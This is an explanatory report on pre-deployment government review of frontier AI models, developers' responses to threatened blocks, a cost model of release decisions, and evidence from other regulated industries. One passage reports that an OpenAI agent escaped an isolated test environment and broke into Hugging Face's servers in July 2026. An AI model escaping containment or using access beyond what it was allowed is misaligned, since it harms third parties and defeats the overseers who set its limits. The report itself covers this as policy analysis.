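# Pre-deployment review of frontier AI models and how developers respond to the threat of a block

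## Review, threat and block: the basic terms and the bodies involved

In a pre-deployment review, a body outside the company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) model examines the model before the company offers it to the general public. The practice is only a few years old. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a government testing institute in 2023. Neither country's law requires developers to give these institutes access to their models, but the largest developers, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have since done so under voluntary agreements.

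In June 2026 the US government went beyond testing and used trade law against Anthropic, which then withdrew its two most capable models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Washington had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Such orders are rare, but a company that expects one may postpone a launch, restrict who can use a model or add safeguards. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of a company's caution comes from that expectation, partly because news coverage often uses the same words for an examination, a warning and an order.

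### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that one model can write, program, translate and analyse, whereas older systems did a single job. Because the definition shifts as the technology advances, lawmakers use measures of computing power, revenue or capability instead.

Computing power here means the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model needs heavier duties from 10²⁵. California's law of 2025, SB 53, also starts at 10²⁶ but applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*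 (White House, 2026), uses capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber skills. Developers can calculate their own operations and revenue in advance, but they can't run the classified test themselves, so they have to ask whether a model is covered. The order calls for a voluntary framework through which they can do that.

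### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model, adjusting it over weeks or months on very large amounts of data. Outside bodies have few ways to intervene at this stage, but a legislature can require the developer to report what it is training, or a court can order it to stop. Florida's attorney general asked for an order to stop in September 2026. The headline of Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, suggests a complete halt. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes a narrower request, to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

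Deployment means making a model available for use, usually in steps. The first is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model for programming, research and testing. Government testers can examine a model at this stage if the company gives them access. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks outside scrutiny should concentrate here. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she argues that commercial pressure will rush any check tied to a launch, and that staff can misuse an unreleased model or adversaries can steal it. She would have someone assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter. An incident in July 2026 supports her view that risk arises before launch, since a check at public launch would have come too late to prevent it. An OpenAI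 agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Limited deployment means releasing a model only to chosen partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, giving it first to 12 companies and then to about 40 more. Officials can help choose the partners. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Trump's order also ties its review to limited deployment. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which can be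 well before public release.

General deployment makes the model available to anyone. This is the "deployment" in "pre-deployment review", though public bodies can still act after it. Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, had been on sale for three days when the government intervened. Intervening after launch does more harm than delaying it, because customers have begun to build on the model and suddenly lose it.

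### Review, threat and block

The clearest example of review is a government laboratory testing a developer's model. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that the testers can measure what the model can do without them. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Review can be voluntary or compulsory, and private auditors can also carry it out if they are independent of the developer and examine the model before general release.

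A regulatory threat is the prospect, stated or inferred, that a public body will restrict a model or its developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made one by telephone on 12 June 2026. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had to fix a security problem fast and that a letter imposing export controls was coming, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic had no legal duty to comply until the letter came. On the official's account, the decision had mostly been made already, which would make the call closer to advance notice. Herrera and Nolan describe a demand that Anthropic either fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes, which would have given the company a choice but little time to make it.

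A binding block is a legally enforceable order that stops a model from being released, used or developed further. Its practical effect can be much broader than its wording. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

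Blocks take two main legal forms. An export-control directive is an order under trade law that forbids giving a technology to foreign persons without a licence. US officials treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export (a "deemed export"), so a trade rule could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a temporary injunction applies while the judge is deciding the case.

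Much of what happened in 2026 fits none of these neatly. Informal pressure is a request or warning from officials that has no legal force but hints at measures that do. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred another way to release its models. When the limits ended, a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had not given clearance because OpenAI had never needed it. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse a request that came two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

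A threat is credible when the developer believes that the public body would carry it out, because the body has both the power and a reason to do so. An anticipatory response is a change that a developer makes before any formal decision because it expects one. Such responses are hard to identify because they are defined by motive, and companies seldom disclose their motives in full. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" while it talked to officials about GPT-5.6, but he did not detail them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The changes may have been a response to a threat or to good technical advice.

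Voluntary review can rest on a threat. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe the framework in Trump's June order as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". The order provides that its section on frontier models creates no power to require a licence or advance clearance, but a later clause preserves all the authority that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control.

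An open proceeding is a hearing, inquiry or lawsuit whose filings or testimony the public can see. Most dealings between developers and testers are closed. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unreleased.

### The bodies that review, threaten and block

- The US Department of Commerce runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.
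- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing centre, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It works through voluntary agreements, and the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* include no power to stop a release. The longer name, shortened to CAISSI, follows an order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order* explains. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays.
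- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests models by agreement with developers. It worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It cannot block a model.
- The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it.
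- State attorneys general are the chief law officers of the US states. They cannot ban a model themselves but can ask a judge to, usually under consumer-protection law. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Eight more attorneys general sued on a single day in October, each in their own state's court, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, report.
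- Legislative committees hold hearings, summon witnesses and draft bills. They have no power over a particular release, though a company may fear the law that follows. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, are tracking the investigations that incoming chairs have promised.
- Courts act only when someone brings a case. They can order a developer to stop, and they can also strike down an order that a government agency has made.

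### How the idea of prior approval arose

The idea that governments should approve AI models before release reached mainstream politics in 2023. On 16 May, two months after OpenAI launched GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out what such a regime would need: safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a regulator with the power to enforce the rules, possibly through licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. Opponents, many of them open-source software developers, objected that licences would protect the companies already big enough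 to obtain one. Congress did not act on the idea.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes these as rules "requiring safety reviews", which overstates them, because the companies ran the tests themselves and officials who received the results gained no power to veto a release.

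California came closer to one in August 2024, when its legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut such a model down completely, and to hold it back if it carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that size and cost are poor guides to danger because a smaller model in a sensitive setting could do as much damage. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's summary in *United States*. New York has passed a comparable law that takes effect in January 2027.

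Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, to remove remaining policies that he regarded as barriers to innovation. Government testing continued because it had never depended on the reporting rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and the Trump administration renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025. Lutnick promised at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. He sent his letter to Anthropic a year and nine days later.

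Compulsory review is back before Congress. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine each covered model. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In the meantime the administration relies on promises made in a White House accord, which six technology executives signed in September. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord asks their companies for internal monitoring teams, independent outside assessments and a board committee to read the results.

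### Events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic releases Mythos to selected partners only | Herrera and Nolan |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review | White House |
| June | Florida sues OpenAI and Altman | Hindustan Times |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Herrera and Nolan |
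| 12 June | Commerce Department orders export controls; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 25 June | Press reports that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 26 June | Commerce Department allows Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users | Mondaq |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Mondaq |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Fortune |
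| August | White House completes its testing framework without publishing it | CBS News |
| 28 September | Florida asks a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI | Law360 |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign the White House accord | Indian Defense News |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | Taylor and colleagues |
| 10 November | House members introduce the American AI Security Act | MeriTalk |
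| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident | Associated Press |

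## How a threat can change a release decision before anything is decided

A developer with a finished model can release it now or delay. If it expects a public body to intervene, both choices have a cost, and comparing the two shows when a threat alone is enough to delay a launch. For simplicity, the calculation below assumes the developer cares only about money and can put a number on its risks. Real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and sometimes the danger the model poses.

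### The cost of a block and the cost of waiting

Suppose a model would earn R dollars a week on general release. If the developer releases it at once, a public body will block it with probability p. A block that lasts T weeks costs R·T in lost revenue, plus a fixed cost, C, for refunds, lawyers, engineers' time and customers who never come back. The expected loss from releasing now is therefore p·(R·T + C).

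Now suppose that the developer waits w weeks and uses the time to repair a weakness or let government testers examine the model. It loses R·w in revenue, plus whatever ground it gives up to rivals, K. In return, the probability of a block falls by some amount, Δp ("delta p", the change in p). Some risk usually remains, so the full comparison is between these two sums:

Release now: p·(R·T + C)

Wait: R·w + K + (p − Δp)·(R·T + C)

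Taking away what the two have in common leaves a short rule. The developer waits if

Δp·(R·T + C) > R·w + K

The left side is the benefit of waiting, and the right side is the loss from it. The probability of a block, p, drops out because a high risk is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the rule can be. Let R be $300 million a week, T three weeks, C $500 million, w two weeks and K zero. A block would cost 3 × $300 million + $500 million = $1.4 billion. Waiting would cost 2 × $300 million = $600 million, about 43% as much, so it saves money only if it cuts the probability of a block by more than about 43 percentage points.

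The rule doesn't include p, but p still limits how much a delay can reduce the risk, because a probability can't fall below zero. If the risk of a block is 30%, even a delay that removed it completely would save only $420 million, so the developer would release. If the risk is 60%, the developer would wait only if it expected the delay to bring the risk below about 17%.

The next table changes one invented number at a time.

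| Change to the example | Loss from a block | Cost of waiting | Δp above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4bn | $0.6bn | 0.43 |
| Block lasts 1 week | $0.8bn | $0.6bn | 0.75 |
| Block lasts 12 weeks | $4.1bn | $0.6bn | 0.15 |
| Developer waits 1 week | $1.4bn | $0.3bn | 0.21 |
| Rivals gain $300m of ground | $1.4bn | $0.9bn | 0.64 |
| Rivals gain $800m of ground | $1.4bn | $1.4bn | 1.00 (never) |

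The length of the block makes a large difference, and it's the number that is hardest for a developer to know in advance. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but Anthropic could not have known that when they began. A small chance of a very long block can therefore matter more than the most likely outcome. If a block has a 90% chance of lasting three weeks and a 10% chance of lasting 40, the average is 6.7 weeks, and the threshold falls from 0.43 to 0.24.

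Competition has the opposite effect. A developer that expects a rival to launch in the same fortnight may decide that no reduction in risk justifies waiting. If the rival faces the same threat and also waits, K shrinks towards zero, so a developer loses less by complying with a threat against the whole industry than with one against it alone.

More revenue doesn't necessarily make a company more careful either. With K at zero, the threshold is w/(T + C/R). If weekly revenue rises to $1 billion and the fixed cost stays at $500 million, the threshold rises from 0.43 to 0.57, because each week of waiting costs more and the fixed cost of a block matters less by comparison.

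### The theory behind the calculation

Multiplying a penalty by its probability comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected benefit than other uses of the same time and resources. A government can therefore discourage offences by making punishment more likely or more severe. The probability of punishment corresponds to p and its severity to R·T + C, and for a company that compares only averages, doubling either has the same effect. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability mattered more. For a small AI company, the size of the loss might matter more, because even an unlikely six-month block could bankrupt it.

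Unlike Becker's offender, a developer under threat may have broken no law. It has to judge whether officials would carry out the threat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, addressed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he asked why anyone should believe a threat that would also hurt the party carrying it out. He answered that the threatening party must either have a reason to go through with it when the time comes or bind itself beforehand so that it can't back down. Blocking a leading AI model hurts the government too, because government agencies and domestic businesses may rely on the model, so developers have reason to doubt some threats.

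Schelling added in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the target must also believe that giving way will spare it. Senator Dianne Feinstein conveyed both the threat and the implied promise in 2017, when she told internet companies that "you have to be the ones to do something about it, or we will". Without that promise, Δp is zero and the company gains nothing by changing its plans. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, draws a related distinction in the law of coercion. A threat is contrived if the threatened action would not have happened had no threat been possible, and anything else is a warning. By this test, Lutnick's call to Amodei was a warning if officials had already decided to act. Such a warning gives a company time to prepare its customers and lawyers, which may reduce C, but no reason to change the model.

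Companies and officials usually talk before anyone decides anything. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) argued in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* that divorce law mainly gives couples a framework for settling their own rights and responsibilities, instead of imposing an outcome. Each spouse can judge an offer against what a court would probably award. A developer and a government department can bargain in the same way, with the department's legal powers as the fallback. But family courts have decided thousands of cases, while courts have decided very few about AI models. Both sides are therefore guessing how a court would rule, and the side that would be hurt less by a wrong guess has the advantage.

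In *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, Glazer and McMillan (1992) model a monopolist that legislators might choose to regulate. A higher price gives the legislators more to gain from regulating, so the firm charges less than it would without the threat. The firm's own conduct therefore determines its risk of regulation, which is the point that matters most for a release decision.

*Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (Saglam, 2018) restates the mechanism in a simple form. Each of N legislators would gain an amount G if someone regulated the firm, but whoever proposes the bill has to pay D, the cost of drafting and promoting it. Each would prefer a colleague to do the work. When nobody can do better by changing plans, the probability that at least one legislator proposes a bill is 1 − (D/G)^(N/(N−1)). With two legislators and a gain of twice the cost, that is 1 −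 0.5², or 75%. If the firm lowers its price until the gain is only 1.25 times the cost, the probability drops by 39 points to 36%, without anyone passing a law. Having more legislators also lowers the probability, because each relies more on the others. With ten legislators and a gain of twice the cost, it is 54% instead of 75%. The same could happen among the many American bodies that can act against an AI developer, though an attorney general who wants the credit for suing first has a reason not to wait.

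Saglam then dropped the assumption that legislators know the firm's costs and simulated the result. The threatened firm always kept its price below the monopoly level, and an inefficient firm restrained its price more. If its costs were close to the highest that officials thought possible, it could charge less than the regulator would have required. A threat can therefore restrain a firm more than the regulation itself would. For the same reason, an AI developer might withhold a model that a reviewer would have passed. But Saglam's firm has no competitors, so it never faces the cost called K above, and an AI developer with close rivals is likely to restrain itself less.

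Outsiders also have to decide whether a campaign for regulation is worth the effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that organising for a new law takes consumers time and money, so companies can deter them through voluntary restraint. Companies can offer less than the law would have delivered, as long as the remaining benefit is too small to justify a campaign. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the *American Political Science Review*, tested a similar idea in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

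### Should regulators govern by threat?

Lawyers have argued about whether officials should use threats. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended them for fast-changing industries. He argued that an agency facing a new technology would otherwise have to either ignore it or write a rule, based on poorly understood facts, that would probably last for years. A warning letter, a speech or a private meeting gives the agency some influence in the meantime. He thought threats much harder to justify in settled industries. Frontier AI fits his description of an uncertain industry better than most of the examples available to him.

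One of those examples involved the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. In 2004 its chairman, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company quickly settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, pointed out that Powell had made no rule for Madison River to break, and that a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the FCC had no jurisdiction over another company's internet service. Under the calculation above, a threat with weak legal backing was still enough to make settling sensible, because fighting would have cost far more than $15,000.

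Brito argued that agencies have options beyond the two Wu offered, writing a rule or doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, send investigators or hold workshops, and American law allows emergency rules when time is short. He also objected to threats made without evidence. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to 78 retailers threatening action if they sold rayon clothing as bamboo, but the letter gave no evidence that they had done so. Wu thought such letters were useful when an agency doesn't know the facts, because a letter may stop the conduct anyway.

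For AI models, Brito's objection is strongest before release, when testers can examine a model if the developer gives them access. Wu's case for agency threats is stronger once a dangerous model is in public use, because people remain exposed to it while the agency gathers facts. His case would be stronger still if the agency had to follow a threat with an investigation and publish its findings.

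Outsiders seldom see threats in time to judge them. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) defines a regulatory threat broadly, as anything that officials with power over a company say or do to suggest that they want it to change its conduct. The definition includes guidelines and reports, which Wu left out, because they can form part of a threatening pattern. Álvarez Ugarte places threats on two scales, from private to public and from informal to formal. To see where they usually fall, he used a court ruling in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. The ruling described 92 dated events from 2021, including 51 emails, 14 meetings, two telephone calls and only 23 public announcements, such as speeches and press conferences. Critics say the court misrepresented some of the exchanges, and the Supreme Court found the record insufficient,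 but the count still gives a fair idea of how such contacts take place. If officials criticise a company in public, private conversations are probably already under way.

### What a developer can do

A company can respond to the threat in ways other than waiting. The responses differ in how much they cost and how much risk of a block they leave, and a company that cares only about money would pick the one with the lowest total expected cost. The figures below, again invented, start from a 50% risk of a block and compare the three-week block in the first example with a twelve-week one.

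| Response | Cost of the response | Remaining risk | Expected total, 3-week block | Expected total, 12-week block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 50% | $700m | $2,050m |
| Wait two weeks | $600m | 10% | $740m | $1,010m |
| Release to partners for two weeks, at half revenue | $300m | 20% | $580m | $1,120m |
| Add safeguards and release now | $100m | 30% | $520m | $1,330m |

If the threatened block would be short, the developer does best by adding safeguards and launching on time, and a full delay is the worst of its four options. If the block would be long, the order of the three precautions reverses and a full delay becomes the best choice. Two companies that agree on the probability of a block may still behave very differently because they disagree about how long it would last.

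The main responses, some of which a company can combine, are these:

- Add safeguards, such as filters that refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The hidden cost is that filters also turn away legitimate users.
- Delay the release and use the time for testing. Delay without a purpose rarely lowers the risk, unless officials lose interest or leave office.
- Release in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This keeps some revenue coming in and produces evidence about how people use the model, but it may let officials influence who the first customers are.
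- Leave a market. TikTok withdrew an app called TikTok Lite from the European Union months after regulators there announced a formal investigation, according to Álvarez Ugarte. Leaving makes most sense where a market brings in a small part of the revenue and a large part of the legal risk.
- Keep the model for internal use. The company loses the sales but keeps the model's help with its own work, and the public is less likely to hear of any danger.
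- Lobby against the restriction, or for a different one. A company may even ask for stricter rules. In a 2008 model by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò, which Saglam summarises, a firm that can comply cheaply does more than the law requires, in order to persuade the regulator to set standards that burden its rival. A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a company feels threatened.
- Say less, by publishing fewer test results or describing a model's abilities more modestly. This costs almost nothing.
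- Call the bluff. Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC’s Bluff* urges television companies to challenge the FCC's powers in court now, without waiting for it to carry out its threats. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to Congress in 2024 that he regretted not having been more outspoken about government pressure during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Outsiders can fairly easily tell when a company delayed or withdrew a model, but they may never learn that it toned down a report or kept a model to itself. Any count of visible responses will therefore probably miss some of the effects of threats.

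### When a threat backfires

A threat works badly if the developer can't tell what would satisfy the officials. Suppose a two-week delay would cut the risk of a block by 60 percentage points if the company fixes the right problem and by nothing otherwise. If the company has even odds of guessing correctly, the expected reduction is 30 points, which is below the 43 needed in the first example, so it launches without a fix. A more nervous company may instead hold back anything the officials might conceivably object to. The officials wanted neither result, and publishing the standard would improve both.

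Deadlines can speed up releases that officials want to slow. If a rule taking effect in two weeks would raise the probability of the $1.4 billion block from 20% to 50%, launching before the deadline has an expected cost of $280 million. Waiting costs $600 million in revenue and leaves an expected loss of $700 million. The developer is $1.02 billion better off launching early, even if two more weeks of testing would have made the model safer. Lawmakers often strengthen this incentive by treating existing products more leniently. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave providers two more years to comply for general-purpose models already on the market by 2 August 2025. Such clauses spare companies from having to change products that customers already use, but a shorter grace period, or one that ends when the model changes substantially, would give companies less reason to rush.

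The most serious problem arises when the penalty falls on the companies that disclose. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw and believes that reporting it would raise the risk of a block from 10% to 30%. Reporting it would have an expected cost of $280 million if the block lasted three weeks, and $820 million if it lasted twelve. Threatening longer blocks gives companies more reason to wait for approval, but also more reason to hide bad results or never run the test. The danger is greater where review is voluntary, as in the United States and Britain, because the developers that give testers the most access also give officials the most grounds to act. Officials can reduce this danger by punishing concealment more heavily than the flaw, and by giving a company that reports a problem time to fix it before they consider a block.

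Threats also become less effective if concessions go unrewarded. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, began storing American users' data in the United States by default to calm fears about its links to the Chinese government. Congress still passed a law against the company in April 2024. Other companies may conclude that concessions achieve little and be less willing to negotiate when an official next makes a threat.

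Changes made in response to a threat may not last. Álvarez Ugarte recounts that Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, and that Zuckerberg's explanation matched what senior officials in the new government were demanding. A developer that adds a safeguard only to please one administration has little reason to keep it if the next one dislikes it.

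## Evidence from other industries on how firms respond to regulatory threats

Few companies will admit that they changed a price or dropped a deal because they feared a regulator, so economists have to infer it from what companies did. The best evidence comes from cases where a threat arrived suddenly and some companies had more to fear from it than others. The US credit card, drug and heating oil industries each faced such a threat between 1979 and 1993. Merger control and drug approval provide a different kind of evidence, because companies there face a standing review instead of a sudden threat.

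### Prices under threat

On 11 November 1991 President George H. W. Bush remarked that he would like to see credit-card rates come down. Two days later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%. The largest card companies charged 19.8% at the time, and almost nobody had expected the vote. Banks lobbied hard, the White House retracted Bush's remark, and within about a week the House looked unlikely to pass the cap. No cap became law, but newspapers kept mentioning the threat until the following April.

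In *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, a working paper published in a journal a year later, Stango (2002) measured how card companies responded to the threat of regulation. The average card rate fell by about half a percentage point within a year and by about two points within three years. In a group of nearly 200 companies, the 20 largest, which politicians were watching, cut their rates in 1992 by between 0.5 and 1.3 points more than the others, depending on the method, though the smallest of his four estimates could have been due to chance. Stango also warned that competition might explain the cuts. AT&T and other newcomers were trying to take business from the large companies at the time, and better credit scoring let lenders offer lower rates to safer customers.

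Share prices gave him a sharper test. In the eleven trading days from 12 November, shares in the large card companies fell 10.6%, while the whole market fell 3.9%. When one of these companies announced a rate cut during the threat, its shares rose 11% to 14% more than usual, and its rivals' shares rose 4% to 6%. Cuts at other times had no measurable effect on the company's own shares, and rivals' shares fell slightly. A price cut normally hurts competitors, so the rivals' gains are hard to explain unless investors thought that each cut made a cap less likely for everyone, meaning that Δp in the last section's calculation was above zero.

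This is unusually direct evidence that firms can benefit from giving way to a regulatory threat, but it rests on only three announcements. A fourth came on 28 April 1992, one day after the date Stango treated as the end of the threat. Counting it as a response to the threat made the estimated gains smaller and less certain.

When one company's restraint also protects its rivals, each company has a reason to let the others hold back. American drug makers had this problem in 1993. In January President Clinton put Hillary Clinton in charge of a health-care task force, and in the spring leaks suggested that it would propose price controls. No company could fend them off alone, because the industry was so fragmented that more than 20 companies made up three-quarters of sales. In March the trade association therefore asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law, so that it could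 enforce a joint promise to keep price rises at the rate of inflation. The department refused on 1 October.

The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, examined the list prices of 106 best-selling drugs. Between April and October 1993 the manufacturers changed 162 of these prices (a drug can have several, one for each strength and package), and 82 of the changes were rises of almost exactly 4.2%. In earlier periods no more than one or two changes had been that size. The industry had promised to follow inflation, but 4.2% was higher than inflation, since consumer prices had not risen by more than 4% a year since July 1991. The nearest match was the previous year's rise in factory-gate drug prices, which the association's president had quoted in a speech.

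Ellison and Wolfram found much less bunching in the prices buyers actually paid. Hospitals and pharmacies negotiate discounts from the list price, and in separate data on antibiotics the 4.2% pattern almost disappeared. The companies may have cared mainly about appearances, or they may have tried to hold prices down and lost control of the result in thousands of separate negotiations. We can't tell which from the study.

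The bunching of price rises at 4.2% is plain in the raw data, but the evidence on which companies restrained themselves is weaker and depends on the method. Ellison and Wolfram expected the companies with the most to lose to be the keenest to hold prices down. They measured this by how long companies' patents had left to run and how much they sold to elderly patients, whose federal insurance offered the government an easy way to control prices. Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to choose 4.2%, but only at a loose standard of statistical significance, and patent life made no clear difference. *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, an earlier version of the paper, had reported that companies with longer patents slowed their price rises in 1992 and 1994, with little difference between companies in 1993.

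*Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm* (Erfle and McMillan, 1990) compares how the same companies priced two unregulated products during the 1979 oil crisis. Households buy heating oil, while residual fuel oil mostly goes to power stations and other large users. When television covered the energy crisis heavily, the major American companies held down their heating-oil prices relative to less visible competitors. Coverage had no such effect on their residual-oil prices. General cost pressures should have affected both products, so the difference suggests that the companies were responding to political pressure.

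Television coverage is a weak measure of the threat, because price rises make news. Erfle and McMillan themselves found, in *Determinants of Network News Coverage of the Oil Industry* (1989), that oil prices and coverage moved together. Ellison and Wolfram pointed out that health-care reform is a cleaner source of pressure, because its rise and fall depended on much more than drug prices. *Regulation via Threats* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1990) found that the oil companies restrained themselves less when the government was busy with other matters, or when turmoil in the Middle East gave them another explanation for high prices.

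None of the three episodes supports the idea that companies wait for officials to lose interest and then reverse their concessions. Card rates stayed low long after 1992, and Ellison and Wolfram found little sign that the most exposed drug companies later raised prices faster to catch up. Stango suspected that the threat to card companies had never fully gone away. When a rumour spread that Clinton was reconsidering a rate cap, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11% in a day, then recovered once the White House denied it. Competition from the newcomers could also have kept rates down, so the card case doesn't prove that concessions last.

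Threatened companies also spend money on politics and publicity. The drug makers with the longest patents tended to increase their political donations most in 1993, although Amgen alone probably accounts for much of that pattern. Oil companies spend most on advertising when they face bad press or the prospect of federal regulation, according to Brown University's *Climate change legislation, media coverage drives ad spending by oil companies* (2019). *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* reports a similar pattern in campaign donations by American electricity companies between 1999 and 2010. A company can do all this without changing its product, so researchers who look only at prices will miss part of the response.

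### When companies must notify a regulator first

In most rich countries, companies planning a large merger must notify a competition authority and wait for its decision. The authority can clear the merger, block it, or agree to a settlement in which the companies sell part of the business or make promises about their conduct. Companies don't know exactly which mergers it will block, so they judge from its decisions on other companies' mergers. A run of blocked mergers should therefore discourage new proposals, including from companies that weren't involved in the blocked ones.

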